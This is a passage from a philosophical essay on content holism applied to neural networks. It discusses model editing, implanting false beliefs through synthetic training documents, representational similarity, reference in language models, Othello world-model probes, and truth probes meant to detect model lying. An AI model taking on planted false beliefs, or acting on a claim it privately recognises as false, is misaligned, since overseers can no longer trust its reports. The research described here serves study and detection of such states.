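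In a side experiment that bears closely on holism, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how diverse they were. At one extreme, all of them were paraphrases of a single description. Diversity made little difference to direct questions about the claim but a large difference to indirect ones. A model could learn to *say* that cakes bake at 450°F from many paraphrases of the same text, but to use the claim elsewhere it needed documents that connected the claim to many other things. A holist would predict this. An atomist can reply that the experiment concerns how a model comes to use a belief, and that the belief's content could be the same in both cases. A less interesting explanation is also possible, because the descriptions included implications of each claim, and some of the supposed consequences may therefore have been in the training documents.

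### Three explanations of a failed consequence

After an edit, a model outputs the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and then gives directions to the tower from the Louvre. One explanation is that the edit made the model produce a new sentence without changing any belief. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity would lean toward a similar explanation for a person. If a woman said "Rome" but otherwise talked about the tower exactly as Parisians do, he would suspect a slip of the tongue or a joke before crediting her with such a strange belief.

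If this explanation is right, edited models should answer the further questions as they did before. Cohen and colleagues tested this by sorting 200 failures for each model and method. After ROME edits, the models gave their old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of these failures. In the rest, they either avoided answering, with words like "unknown", or produced a wrong name or unrelated text. So the edits usually did more than teach the model a sentence, but their other effects were mostly not the changes that the new fact logically required.

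Those wrong names, the loss of unrelated facts, and the collapse after 1,000 edits suggest that the method damaged the model. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between a model's internal representations, as the formula for the ROME edit would also lead one to expect. To the extent that this is right, the failures are evidence about the editing method and don't show that the model lacked coherent beliefs before the edit.

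The third explanation is that the network never had a connected belief about the Eiffel Tower, only separate fragments about where it is, what language people speak around it, and which river is nearby. These used to agree because they all came from texts about the same world, so changing one would leave the others as they were. The experiments with prompts count against a strong version of this explanation. The same LLaMA model that couldn't draw the consequences of an edit to its weights drew most of the right conclusions from "Imagine that…", so it could connect the facts when the new one was in the prompt. A weaker version could still be true, in which the model can work out a consequence but gives an answer it stored earlier when nothing prompts it to do so.

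People do this too. In another example from Ramsey and colleagues, a man who has long believed that the keys are in the refrigerator keeps looking for them in the bedroom. They cite the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who notes that such absent-mindedness is common in novels and in life, and sometimes has disastrous results. We don't say that the man lacks the belief, and we don't expect him to revise everything at once when he first hears where the keys are. It may not occur to him, for example, that they aren't in his jacket.

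If somebody asks the man in the bedroom where his keys are, he will probably stop and go to the kitchen. He didn't think of what he knew, and a question is usually enough to remind him. The edited models, however, failed even when they were asked the question. But the models of 2023 had to answer at once, and a person who has just learned that a friend has moved to Rome may also give a few wrong answers if she has no time to think. It would be fairer to compare people with models that can reason first and have met the fact in more than one setting. The models trained on 40,000 documents come closer to this and behave more like people who hold a belief.

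After training on a false inverse cube law, a model used it to solve physics problems and changed its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars accordingly. But when researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false. A student who thinks his textbook is wrong but uses its formula because the examiner expects it would behave similarly. We would say that the student knows what the book claims but doesn't believe it, because we assume he wants to pass. To say the same of the model, we would first need a reason to think it wants something similar.

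## Comparing content across differently wired networks

On the strongest version of content holism, the content of each belief depends on every other belief. When the woman with the umbrella hears that the corner shop has changed its hours, she therefore also comes to believe something slightly different about the weather, though she seems to have kept her belief that it will rain. For the same reason, she and her neighbour can't share a single belief unless they agree about everything. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore made these consequences the best-known objection to holism in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992).

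Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, explains that a psychological law such as "people who believe it will rain take umbrellas" would then be useless, because it would apply to only one person at one moment. Nobody else would share the belief, and that person would no longer have it a minute later. There could still be beliefs with contents, but they would be very different from what we thought they were.

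The objection applies only to a very demanding kind of holism. In their book, Fodor and Lepore officially define a holistic property as one that nothing can have unless many other things have it too. That requires a believer to have many beliefs, but doesn't say which ones. A footballer can't be a goalkeeper without team-mates, but he is still the goalkeeper after the coach substitutes a defender. To get the alarming results, Ludwig adds that each content is what it is partly because of what every other content is. He doubts that anyone has seriously held this view, and argues that it contradicts itself:

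1. Two beliefs are different only if someone could have at least one of them without the other.
2. If strong holism is true, nobody could have either of two beliefs without the other, because a change in one changes them all.
3. So nobody has more than one belief.
4. But strong holism also says that every believer has many beliefs.

The first premise allows for one-way connections. Perhaps nobody can believe that something is a giraffe without believing that it is an animal, but people can believe that it is an animal without believing that it is a giraffe. A holist may still reject the premise, since a triangle has three distinct corners even though none can exist without the others. Ludwig thinks that two contents nobody could have separately would have no separate roles. The holist can answer that the woman goes to the umbrella stand because of one belief and stays away from the shop because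 of the other. But if any change anywhere alters both beliefs, it is hard to say why we should attribute these effects to two beliefs rather than to her whole state of mind.

### Some relations, or similar ones

Most holists therefore look for a way to let people share content despite their disagreements. One way is to count only some relations, so that the shop's hours have no bearing on what the woman believes about rain. Molecularists take this approach, but have found it difficult to say which relations count. Another way is to hold that a content depends on all the relations but doesn't change every time one of them does, as in the earlier example of the man and his mugs.

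Atomism avoids the objection, but *Reference and Naturalism* uses Saul Kripke's story of Pierre to show a problem with it. As a child in Paris, Pierre learns to say "Londres est jolie". Later he settles in an ugly part of London, picks up English from his neighbours and says "London is not pretty", without realising that this is the same city. If the content of a name is just the thing it stands for, Pierre believes that one city both is and isn't pretty. Yet he reasons perfectly well. To make sense of him, we have to recognise two ways in which he thinks of London, distinguished by the inferences he draws.

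Fodor's answer was that Pierre has two different symbols in his head. But someone can make the same mistake with one name. He may hear of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman and not realise that they are the same man. We could suppose that he has two inner symbols here as well, but our only reason would be that he reasons as if there were two men, so we would again be relying on relations between his beliefs.

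The most popular reply is that people need only have *similar* contents. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity isn't enough. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but if Nixon is in a coma, "Nixon is dead" is false. A theory on which "is dead" means only something similar to being dead doesn't tell us when the sentence is true. Explanations of action have the same problem, since someone who wants a diamond won't be satisfied with an imitation, however similar.

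The diamond example is a weaker objection to holism than it seems. It shows that a woman's desire and her belief about how to satisfy it must concern the same thing. Both belong to one mind, so a holist can say that "diamond" has exactly the same content in each. The holist needs similarity of content only when comparing her with someone else or with her past self. "People do what they believe will get them what they want" can then be true of everyone, even if no two people want quite the same thing.

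But the holist's reply is incomplete without a measure of similarity between contents, because, as Fodor and Lepore point out, things are always similar in some respect. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not much like explosions.

### Content as a position in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought that neural networks provided a measure of how similar two contents are. The activations of a layer are a list of numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. A layer of three units gives a three-dimensional space, and each input puts the network at a point in it. Churchland proposed that the content of a state is its position in such a space relative to other states, and that states with similar contents lie close together. In his simplified illustration, each face has a position in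 a space whose dimensions are features of faces, such as the width of the nose, so faces that look alike are near one another. He guessed that people use at least twenty dimensions for faces.

Fodor and Lepore called this "state-space semantics" and objected that it assumes what it should explain. We can infer similarity from closeness in a space only if we know what the dimensions stand for. If we replace nose width with the weight of the face's owner, neighbouring faces will no longer look alike. Two people's spaces may also have different dimensions. In one of their examples, you think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your idea of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that I lack, and the theory doesn't determine how similar our ideas are.

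They also asked what gives the dimensions their own content, since their position in the same space can't. Churchland seemed to think that causal connections with the world do, so that one dimension stands for redness because red things affect it. But if a causal connection is enough for redness, an atomist will ask why it isn't enough for dogs, in which case positions in the space wouldn't be needed to explain content.

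The same difficulty arises for actual networks. If one network has three hidden units and another has seven, their activations are points in different spaces. Even if both have three, each starts training from different random weights, so the second unit of one may have a completely different function from the second unit of the other.

### Comparing distances instead of units

Aarre Laakso, a philosopher, and Garrison Cottrell, a computer scientist, answered that nobody has to match the dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accept that relations to other states determine a state's content. They deny that we can't compare those relations across networks, and their method, which they developed further in a paper of 2000, compares distances. For each network, researchers record the hidden activations for the same inputs and measure the distance between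 every pair of points. With *m* inputs, this gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. They then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances:

*r = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(eᵢ − ē) / √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² × Σ(eᵢ − ē)²]*

Here *dᵢ* and *eᵢ* are the distances for the same pair of inputs in the two networks, and *d̄* and *ē* are the averages. The result is 1 if the distances rise and fall together perfectly, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging one of the spaces does not change the result.

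Suppose that three imaginary networks process a red, an orange and a blue sample.

| | Network X (two units) | Network Y (three units) | Network Z (one unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 |
| Orange | (0.3, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.5 |
| Blue | (0, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| Distance red–orange | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Distance red–blue | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Distance orange–blue | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

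X and Y have different numbers of units, and any activations they share are coincidental. But every distance in Y is twice the corresponding distance in X, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, and by this measure X and Y represent the three colours in the same way. In Z, red is close to blue and far from orange, and the correlation between its distances and those in X is −0.24.

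In the experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different networks received the samples in different encodings, four in all, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to the sense organs of different species. The first encoding used twelve numbers for the light at different wavelengths. The second wrote those numbers as 96 binary digits, and the third spread each number over five units. The fourth used only the three digits of the sample's place in the list. They trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units but different random starting weights.

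Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding and above 0.8 across the first three encodings. Networks that received the list numbers had somewhat lower correlations with the others. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units and again found similar representations.

Part of this agreement was already present in the inputs. The first and third encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training. The binary encoding is more informative, because its inputs correlated at only about 0.6 with those two, yet its hidden activations agreed with theirs much better. Even the list numbers carried some information about colour, since the list put all the reds first, then all the yellows, and so on.

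Training on the same five labels also pushed the networks towards agreement. Two networks might each send every red sample to one point, every yellow sample to another, and so on, with the five points equally far apart. Their correlation would be 1, but this would show only that they sort the samples the same way.

Churchland called the method "a decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. They had asked how to compare spaces whose dimensions are properties, such as nose width or distance from Guadalajara. In the spaces that Laakso and Cottrell compared, each dimension is a unit and each coordinate is that unit's level of activity. Even a perfect method for matching states across brains would not by itself show that the matched states have the same content.

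This reply only half succeeds. If content consists in the pattern of distances, as Laakso and Cottrell propose, nobody has to interpret the dimensions first, and people with different dimensions can still have similar contents. This gives the holist the measure of similarity they needed. But the comparison works only because the experimenters know which sample caused each activation. They label one point in each network "red sample 20" and then compare the distances from it. They can learn this way whether two networks arrange the samples alike, but not that the points are about colours, since they supplied that themselves when they labelled the points.

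### Larger networks, and matching without labels

Neuroscientists had a similar problem comparing computer models with brains, since a unit in a model has no obvious counterpart among the cells or regions that a scanner records. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced the comparison of distances to neuroscience. Machine-learning researchers later applied related measures to much larger networks.

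In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. One test compared image models with language models. For each photograph, they found the photographs that an image model placed nearest to it, and checked how many of the corresponding captions a language model placed nearest to that photograph's caption. If four of the ten nearest neighbours are the same, the score is 0.4. More capable language models agreed better with image models. The highest score was about 0.16, well above the 0.01 or so that chance would produce in a collection of a thousand items, but far below the score of 1 that would mean complete agreement.

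Rishi Jha and colleagues went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers. They trained a translator between two models' embeddings without the texts or any information about which embeddings corresponded. They trained it mainly to produce embeddings that looked like the second model's own and that yielded the originals when translated back. The translations were close to the embeddings the second model would have given the same texts. This worried the researchers, because someone who stole a database of embeddings could learn a good deal about the documents behind them.

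This result weakens Fodor and Lepore's challenge considerably. Two models can have different units, different numbers of dimensions and different training data, and the overall shape of one model's space may still be distinctive enough to match it to the other's. But people wrote the texts that both models learned from, and most of those texts concern the same things, so the match may reflect habits of writing as much as the world.

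Similar distances also don't show that two systems work in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrate how such comparisons can mislead researchers about mechanism. Suppose that all the photographs of cows in a collection show grass, and all the photographs of boats show water. A network that responds to shapes and a network that responds to backgrounds could have nearly the same pattern of distances, and would differ only on photographs that break the pairing, such as one of a cow on a beach. The choice of measure matters too. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete" with competing measures and calls for agreement on basic principles.

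### Same sentences, different objects

Even a perfect match between two networks would not settle what either of them is about. This follows from a general argument about reference. Hilary Putnam gave its best-known version in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). The argument extends the reinterpretation that made the arithmetic machine's numerals stand for double their usual numbers.

A small language describes three people, Ann, Bea and Cal. Ann is the tallest, Cal is the shortest, and only Ann sings. In the shifted reading, each name stands for the next person along, and the predicates shift in the same way.

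| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | Bea |
| "Bea" | Bea | Cal |
| "Cal" | Cal | Ann |
| "sings" is true of | Ann | Bea |
| "is taller than" is true of | Ann and Bea, Ann and Cal, Bea and Cal | Bea and Cal, Bea and Ann, Cal and Ann |

"Ann sings" is true on the ordinary reading because Ann sings, and true on the shifted reading because "Ann" stands for Bea and "sings" is reinterpreted so that it is true of Bea. "Cal is taller than Ann" is false on both readings. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so all entailments and contradictions stay the same. If a word's content consisted only of its logical relations to other words, nothing would make "Ann" stand for Ann rather than Bea.

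We can do the same with all the objects in the world and all the words in a language. Looking only at relations among the speaker's internal states doesn't help, because the shift changes nothing inside her. Comparing her with someone else doesn't help either, since we can shift both readings together.

One reply is that the shifted reading is perverse because it makes "sings" mean something like "comes just after a singer on the list Ann, Bea, Cal, Ann", whereas David Lewis argued that words stand for natural properties where possible. Another reply is that Ann, not Bea, causes people to say "Ann". Both replies may be right, but each relies on something beyond the relations among a speaker's states. A holist can accept this, since content may depend both on a state's relations to all the others and on facts about the world outside.

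### How far internal relations can go

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that internal relations mostly determine meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture important aspects of meaning because meaning comes largely from conceptual role, the part a concept plays in thinking. The view is most plausible for logical words, which don't stand for objects. A system uses "and" to mean *and* if it infers *A and B* from *A* and *B*, and infers each of the parts from *A and B*.

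*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that electrical circuits have the same structure. An AND-gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, but its states could represent a light being on or off, or nothing at all. The gate's structure doesn't settle which logical word it expresses either. If 1 stands for true, the gate computes "and", but if 0 stands for true, the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the gate computes "or". A defender of conceptual role can reply that a thinker, unlike a gate, asserts what she takes to be true and acts on it, which shows which value stands for true. This is a good reply, but it depends on what she does as well as on relations among her inner states.

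An experiment with small networks supports the other side. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, asked whether anyone could tell what a unit represents from its relations to other units alone. He trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output units, one for each digit, and he scrambled their order. He measured how similar the incoming weights were for every pair of output units. He then tried all 3,628,800 possible orderings to find the one whose similarities best matched the average pattern from five networks whose order he knew.

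For ordinary networks, this method identified 38% of the units correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. For networks trained with dropout, which switches off some hidden units at random during training, it identified all of them. The two kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. So even when two systems are equally good at a task, the relations inside one can be much better evidence of what its parts represent.

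Lässig also repeated the test with fewer units. With only two, the method did no better than chance, because their similarity is the same in both directions, so swapping them changes nothing. Each additional unit made the pattern less symmetrical and the matches more reliable. This result favors holism, since a unit's relations to the others identified it only when there were enough of them. A decoder was also substantially less accurate when given only one unit's similarities to the others, without the others' similarities to one another.

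Lässig argues that his method discovers structure in the networks, whereas a convention for reading computer files imposes it. But he began with five networks whose units he had already labelled, and he knew that the candidates were ten digits. He acknowledges that he measured ambiguity only within a context, and suggests that this limit is practical, because a decoder could also tell from the weights whether a network had learned digits or pictures of clothing. The permutation argument suggests that the limit is not only practical. Suppose that a foreign post office uses the same ten shapes but its "3" means eight. A network trained on its envelopes could have the same weights as one of Lässig's. The relations would identify the unit for that shape, but not the number the shape stands for.

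### Whether a language model's words refer

The same question arises on a larger scale for models that learn from text alone. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* imagines a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts were otherwise the same as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same outputs. The permutation argument shows how this could happen, since words can be reinterpreted in a way that leaves the same sentences true. So the internals of a text-trained model cannot by themselves determine whether its words have English or English* meanings.

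A model's words may still have meaning. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that what the words refer to depends on where the model got them. Suppose that Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Her only belief about Peano is wrong, but she still refers to him because she got the name from people who were already using it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a language model's training texts also consist of words with histories of use, and that those histories can give the model's words their reference. On this view, two models with identical weights could refer to different things if one had learned from English and the other from English*. Davidson's Swampman has no such history, so his words could not get their reference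 this way.

If this is right, an interpreter can know what a model's "Peano" refers to without examining the network's internals. She does need a causal fact about where the training texts came from.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* replies that borrowing a name requires an intention. In Kripke's example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. Intentions also settle ambiguities. If a woman mistakes a cricket bat for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", her listeners will naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, but what she said is false because she meant the animal. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any intention needed for borrowing must be slight, perhaps only an intention to speak the community's language. They know of no clear argument that models can't have it.

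*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues against such intentions partly by claiming that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether a text is about caves or cricket. That is true where the word enters the network, but in later layers the activations for "bat" also depend on the surrounding words, so a model can represent the two cases differently. The paper adds that activations, like marks, have infinitely many possible interpretations. But the woman's concepts do too, and if something settles what they refer to, we need a reason why nothing similar could do so for the model.

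Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, think that histories of use help at most with names and with words for natural kinds, such as "water". It is unclear what object the history of "democracy" would lead back to, or which place a model could mean by "here". They also hold that words don't refer at all and that people refer by using them. Yet they see that if a model's outputs are about nothing, its claim that Peano taught in Bologna can't be false about Peano, though we want to call it false. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* accepts this consequence and says that we only pretend that the outputs have meanings, which is often a useful way to learn things.

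An obvious compromise is to use internal relations to explain how a thinker conceives of things, and history or causes to explain what she refers to. Fodor and Lepore ask of such views, in a line quoted in *Reference and Naturalism*, "what keeps the two notions of content stuck together?" The compromise seems to allow a sentence that a thinker uses in reasoning as we use "4 is a prime number" but that is true if and only if water is wet. Lucy's case shows that the two kinds of content can differ slightly, since almost everything she believes about Peano is really true of Gödel. If a model learned the word "water" from our texts but used it in every sentence as we use "four", its history would favour interpreting the word as "water", while the principle of charity would favour "four".

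## Reading content from inside a network: Othello and truth probes

A language model's training texts include what people have written about Peano and water, so it is hard to tell how much of the content in its activations the model derived rather than copied. This is easier to tell with board games, because researchers can train a network on nothing but lists of moves and know exactly which position each list leads to.

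The best-studied case is Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, but a list of moves records only where the players placed their discs.

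### A network that saw only lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. Its vocabulary was sixty tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and nothing in the tokens indicated that C4 is next to B4. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal in 0.01% of positions from new games, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%. A lookup table like Block's would have had no entries for games that began with the fourth.

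They then trained probes to classify each square from the activations as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network, both kinds had error rates of about 25% or more.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this with throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might decode the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a further doubt about nonlinear probes, which is that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The same kind of probe couldn't recover the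 board from an untrained network's activations, which is some evidence against this. But training might have arranged the information about moves so that a probe could easily compute the board from it.

Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output was the same board with one disc flipped. They did this in several layers, because the next layer tended to undo a change made in only one. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. In 1,000 positions, they compared the moves the network ranked highest with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the intervention to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

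According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream philosophical theories require a representation to carry information about something, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting. The altered network meets the last requirement too, because its internal state represents a white disc as black and its moves suit that incorrect board.

### Mine or yours

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network with different labels. The probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They classified 99.6% of the squares correctly, while linear probes for black and white never did better than 75%.

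Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let *owner* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *turn* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then, with 1 for black and −1 for white,

*colour = owner × turn*

If White is about to move and a disc belongs to the opponent, the product of turn and owner is −1 × −1 = 1, so the disc is black. A linear probe can add activations but can't multiply one by another. So if a network represents the owner and the turn separately, its activations determine the colour, but a linear probe for colour will still fail.

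The new labels also made it easier to intervene. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations in each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, which was about as good as the earlier, more complicated method. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty".

The experimenters' choice of contents therefore affected what they found. Li and colleagues looked for black and white, and concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear in an essential way. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this a nonlinear representation of distance, while someone thinking of Newton's law of gravitation, which uses the square of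 the distance, would call it a linear representation of the squared distance.

Once we know whose turn it is, calling a disc black or white carries the same information as calling it "mine" or "yours". To choose between these descriptions, we need evidence about how the network works. Some of the components that pass information between moves attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's, which favours "mine" and "yours". But no such evidence can rule out a reading that replaces every square with its mirror image across the diagonal from A1 to H8 and renames the moves to match. This reflection leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged, so every legal game remains legal. This is a smaller version of the permutation argument about names and people.

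The score of a probe also means little without something to compare it with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring it between a floor, which is how well someone could do from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, which is how well anyone could do from the whole input:

*share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

For Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. The floor for black, white and empty is 0.80, the accuracy of a predictor that uses who played on each square but ignores the flips. The linear probe for colour scored 0.74, which is worse than that predictor, so it recovered (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.3 of the gap between floor and ceiling. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the gap above its own floor. This is good evidence that the activations contain the results of the flips, but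 Garg's method doesn't test whether the network uses them.

### How the network uses the board

Nanda and colleagues found that the network doesn't always rely on its representation of the board. From about the middle of a game, it often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it had the whole board right. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet changing the represented board still changed the moves in these late positions, so the network may have two ways of reaching the same move.

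Later tests give conflicting results on how much the board matters. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on games with different rules and found that a probe for standard Othello could also be used to alter the internal board in a variant, with comparable success. This suggests that a network can use one internal board for more than one set of rules.

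*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found only a weak causal link between the board a probe recovers and the moves a model predicts. When specially chosen sequences led a model to make an illegal move, the probe's board was closer to the true position than the model's move was. A model may therefore encode information about the board without using it to choose a move.

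Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network briefly on a small sample, and checked its predictions for other games. A network that relied on the board would give the same label to games that lead to the same position and would usually distinguish games that lead to different ones. A transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer that had never seen Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure, learning the game hadn't helped.

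When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output whole boards, the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct ones. They concluded that the networks tend to group positions by which moves are legal. The content of the internal state might then be closer to "these are the legal next moves" than to "this is where all the discs are". The probes don't refute this, because Nanda and colleagues trained their probe on millions of games with every square labelled, so the probe could learn to pick out distinctions that make little difference to what the network does.

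### Why truth probes failed on "not"

Researchers have also looked for beliefs by training probes to separate true statements, such as "Paris is in France", from false ones, such as "Paris is in Japan". A probe that works on new statements may be detecting what the model takes to be true. Azaria and Mitchell described an early probe of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023).

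Burns and colleagues had found a way to train a probe without telling it which statements were true, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They presented each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looked for a probe that gave these two versions probabilities *p* and *q* that made the following sum as small as possible:

*(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²*

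The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which prevents the probe from giving everything a probability of one half.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Probes trained on affirmative statements did badly on similar statements containing "not". Probes trained without labels could satisfy the formula well and still identify true statements poorly. Many properties besides truth would satisfy it. If most people would accept a statement, for example, they would usually reject its negation, so a probe for popular opinion would satisfy the formula just as well.

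In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark compared affirmative and negated statements. They found that true and false statements formed separate clusters in a language model's activations, so a single direction could tell them apart. But in smaller models, the direction for affirmative statements differed from the one for negated statements. Probes trained on both kinds of statement transferred better to new subjects.

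Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the pattern in *Truth is Universal* (2024). On their account, two directions matter, *G* and *P*:

*activation ≈ centre + τG + τpP*

Here *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose *G* is (3, 0), *P* is (0, 4) and the centre is (0, 0). A probe trained only on affirmative statements will use the direction (3, 4), which best separates the true ones from the false ones, while a probe trained on both kinds can use (3, 0). To score a statement, each probe multiplies the two activations by the matching numbers in its direction and adds the results, and a positive score means "true".

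| Statement | Activation | Affirmatives-only probe | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 4) | 25 | 9 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−3, −4) | −25 | −9 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (3, −4) | −7 | 9 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−3, 4) | 7 | −9 |

The affirmatives-only probe gets both negated statements wrong because the direction *P* tracks whether a statement would be true without its "not". For affirmative statements, that is the same as being true, so the probe's training did not distinguish the two contents. Further examples were enough to exclude the wrong reading, as with the first output of the arithmetic machine.

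Garg has since checked how much of the success of Marks and Tegmark's probes could come from wording alone. A classifier that saw only the text was right 97% to 99% of the time on statements about which of two numbers is larger, so a probe's high accuracy on these statements is very weak evidence that it detects truth. Transfer to other subjects was much better evidence. A text classifier trained on the number statements did no better than chance on Spanish translations, but the published probes were 97% accurate. Probes trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities were 96% to 99% accurate on negated translations, where the text classifier was again at chance.

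### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein asked what else an internal state would need before anyone could reasonably treat it as something like a belief. They proposed four conditions:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model could be expected to know.
- **Coherence:** its values for different statements fit together logically. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1, and it shouldn't give "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" more than 0.9.
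- **Uniformity:** the same representation works across subjects, so that there isn't one for geography and an unrelated one for chemistry.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation when it produces its outputs.

Accuracy and coherence are much the same as the principle of charity, but applied to internal states instead of to what a speaker says. Coherence is a holist condition because nobody can check it for a single statement. A value of 0.9 for "Paris is in France" is coherent or incoherent only in relation to the values for related statements. An atomist can accept coherence as a good test for finding beliefs and still deny that it gives them their content.

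Use is a causal condition, so testing for it requires an intervention. A state could be accurate, coherent and uniform but have no effect on the model's output, just as a person may have a reason and not act on it. Marks and Tegmark shifted a model's activations along the truth direction, which made it label false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the model uses the direction when classifying statements, but it doesn't show that the direction helps produce answers in other tasks, such as giving travel advice.

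These conditions can also conflict. Someone who looks for a perfectly coherent state may find one that fits the logic of the statements but hardly affects the model's behaviour. The state that does affect it may be only partly coherent, like a person's beliefs about rhubarb and plant chemistry. Imperfect coherence alone would not show that the model has no beliefs.

### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers use truth probes to look for a belief in a single state. To find an inference, they have to follow several states as one leads to another. They usually begin by looking for features, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to something recognisable. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes tests of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's models. The feature responded to descriptions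 of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and most strongly only when the bridge was the subject. When researchers amplified the feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge, even when asked which McDonald's food has the most calories.

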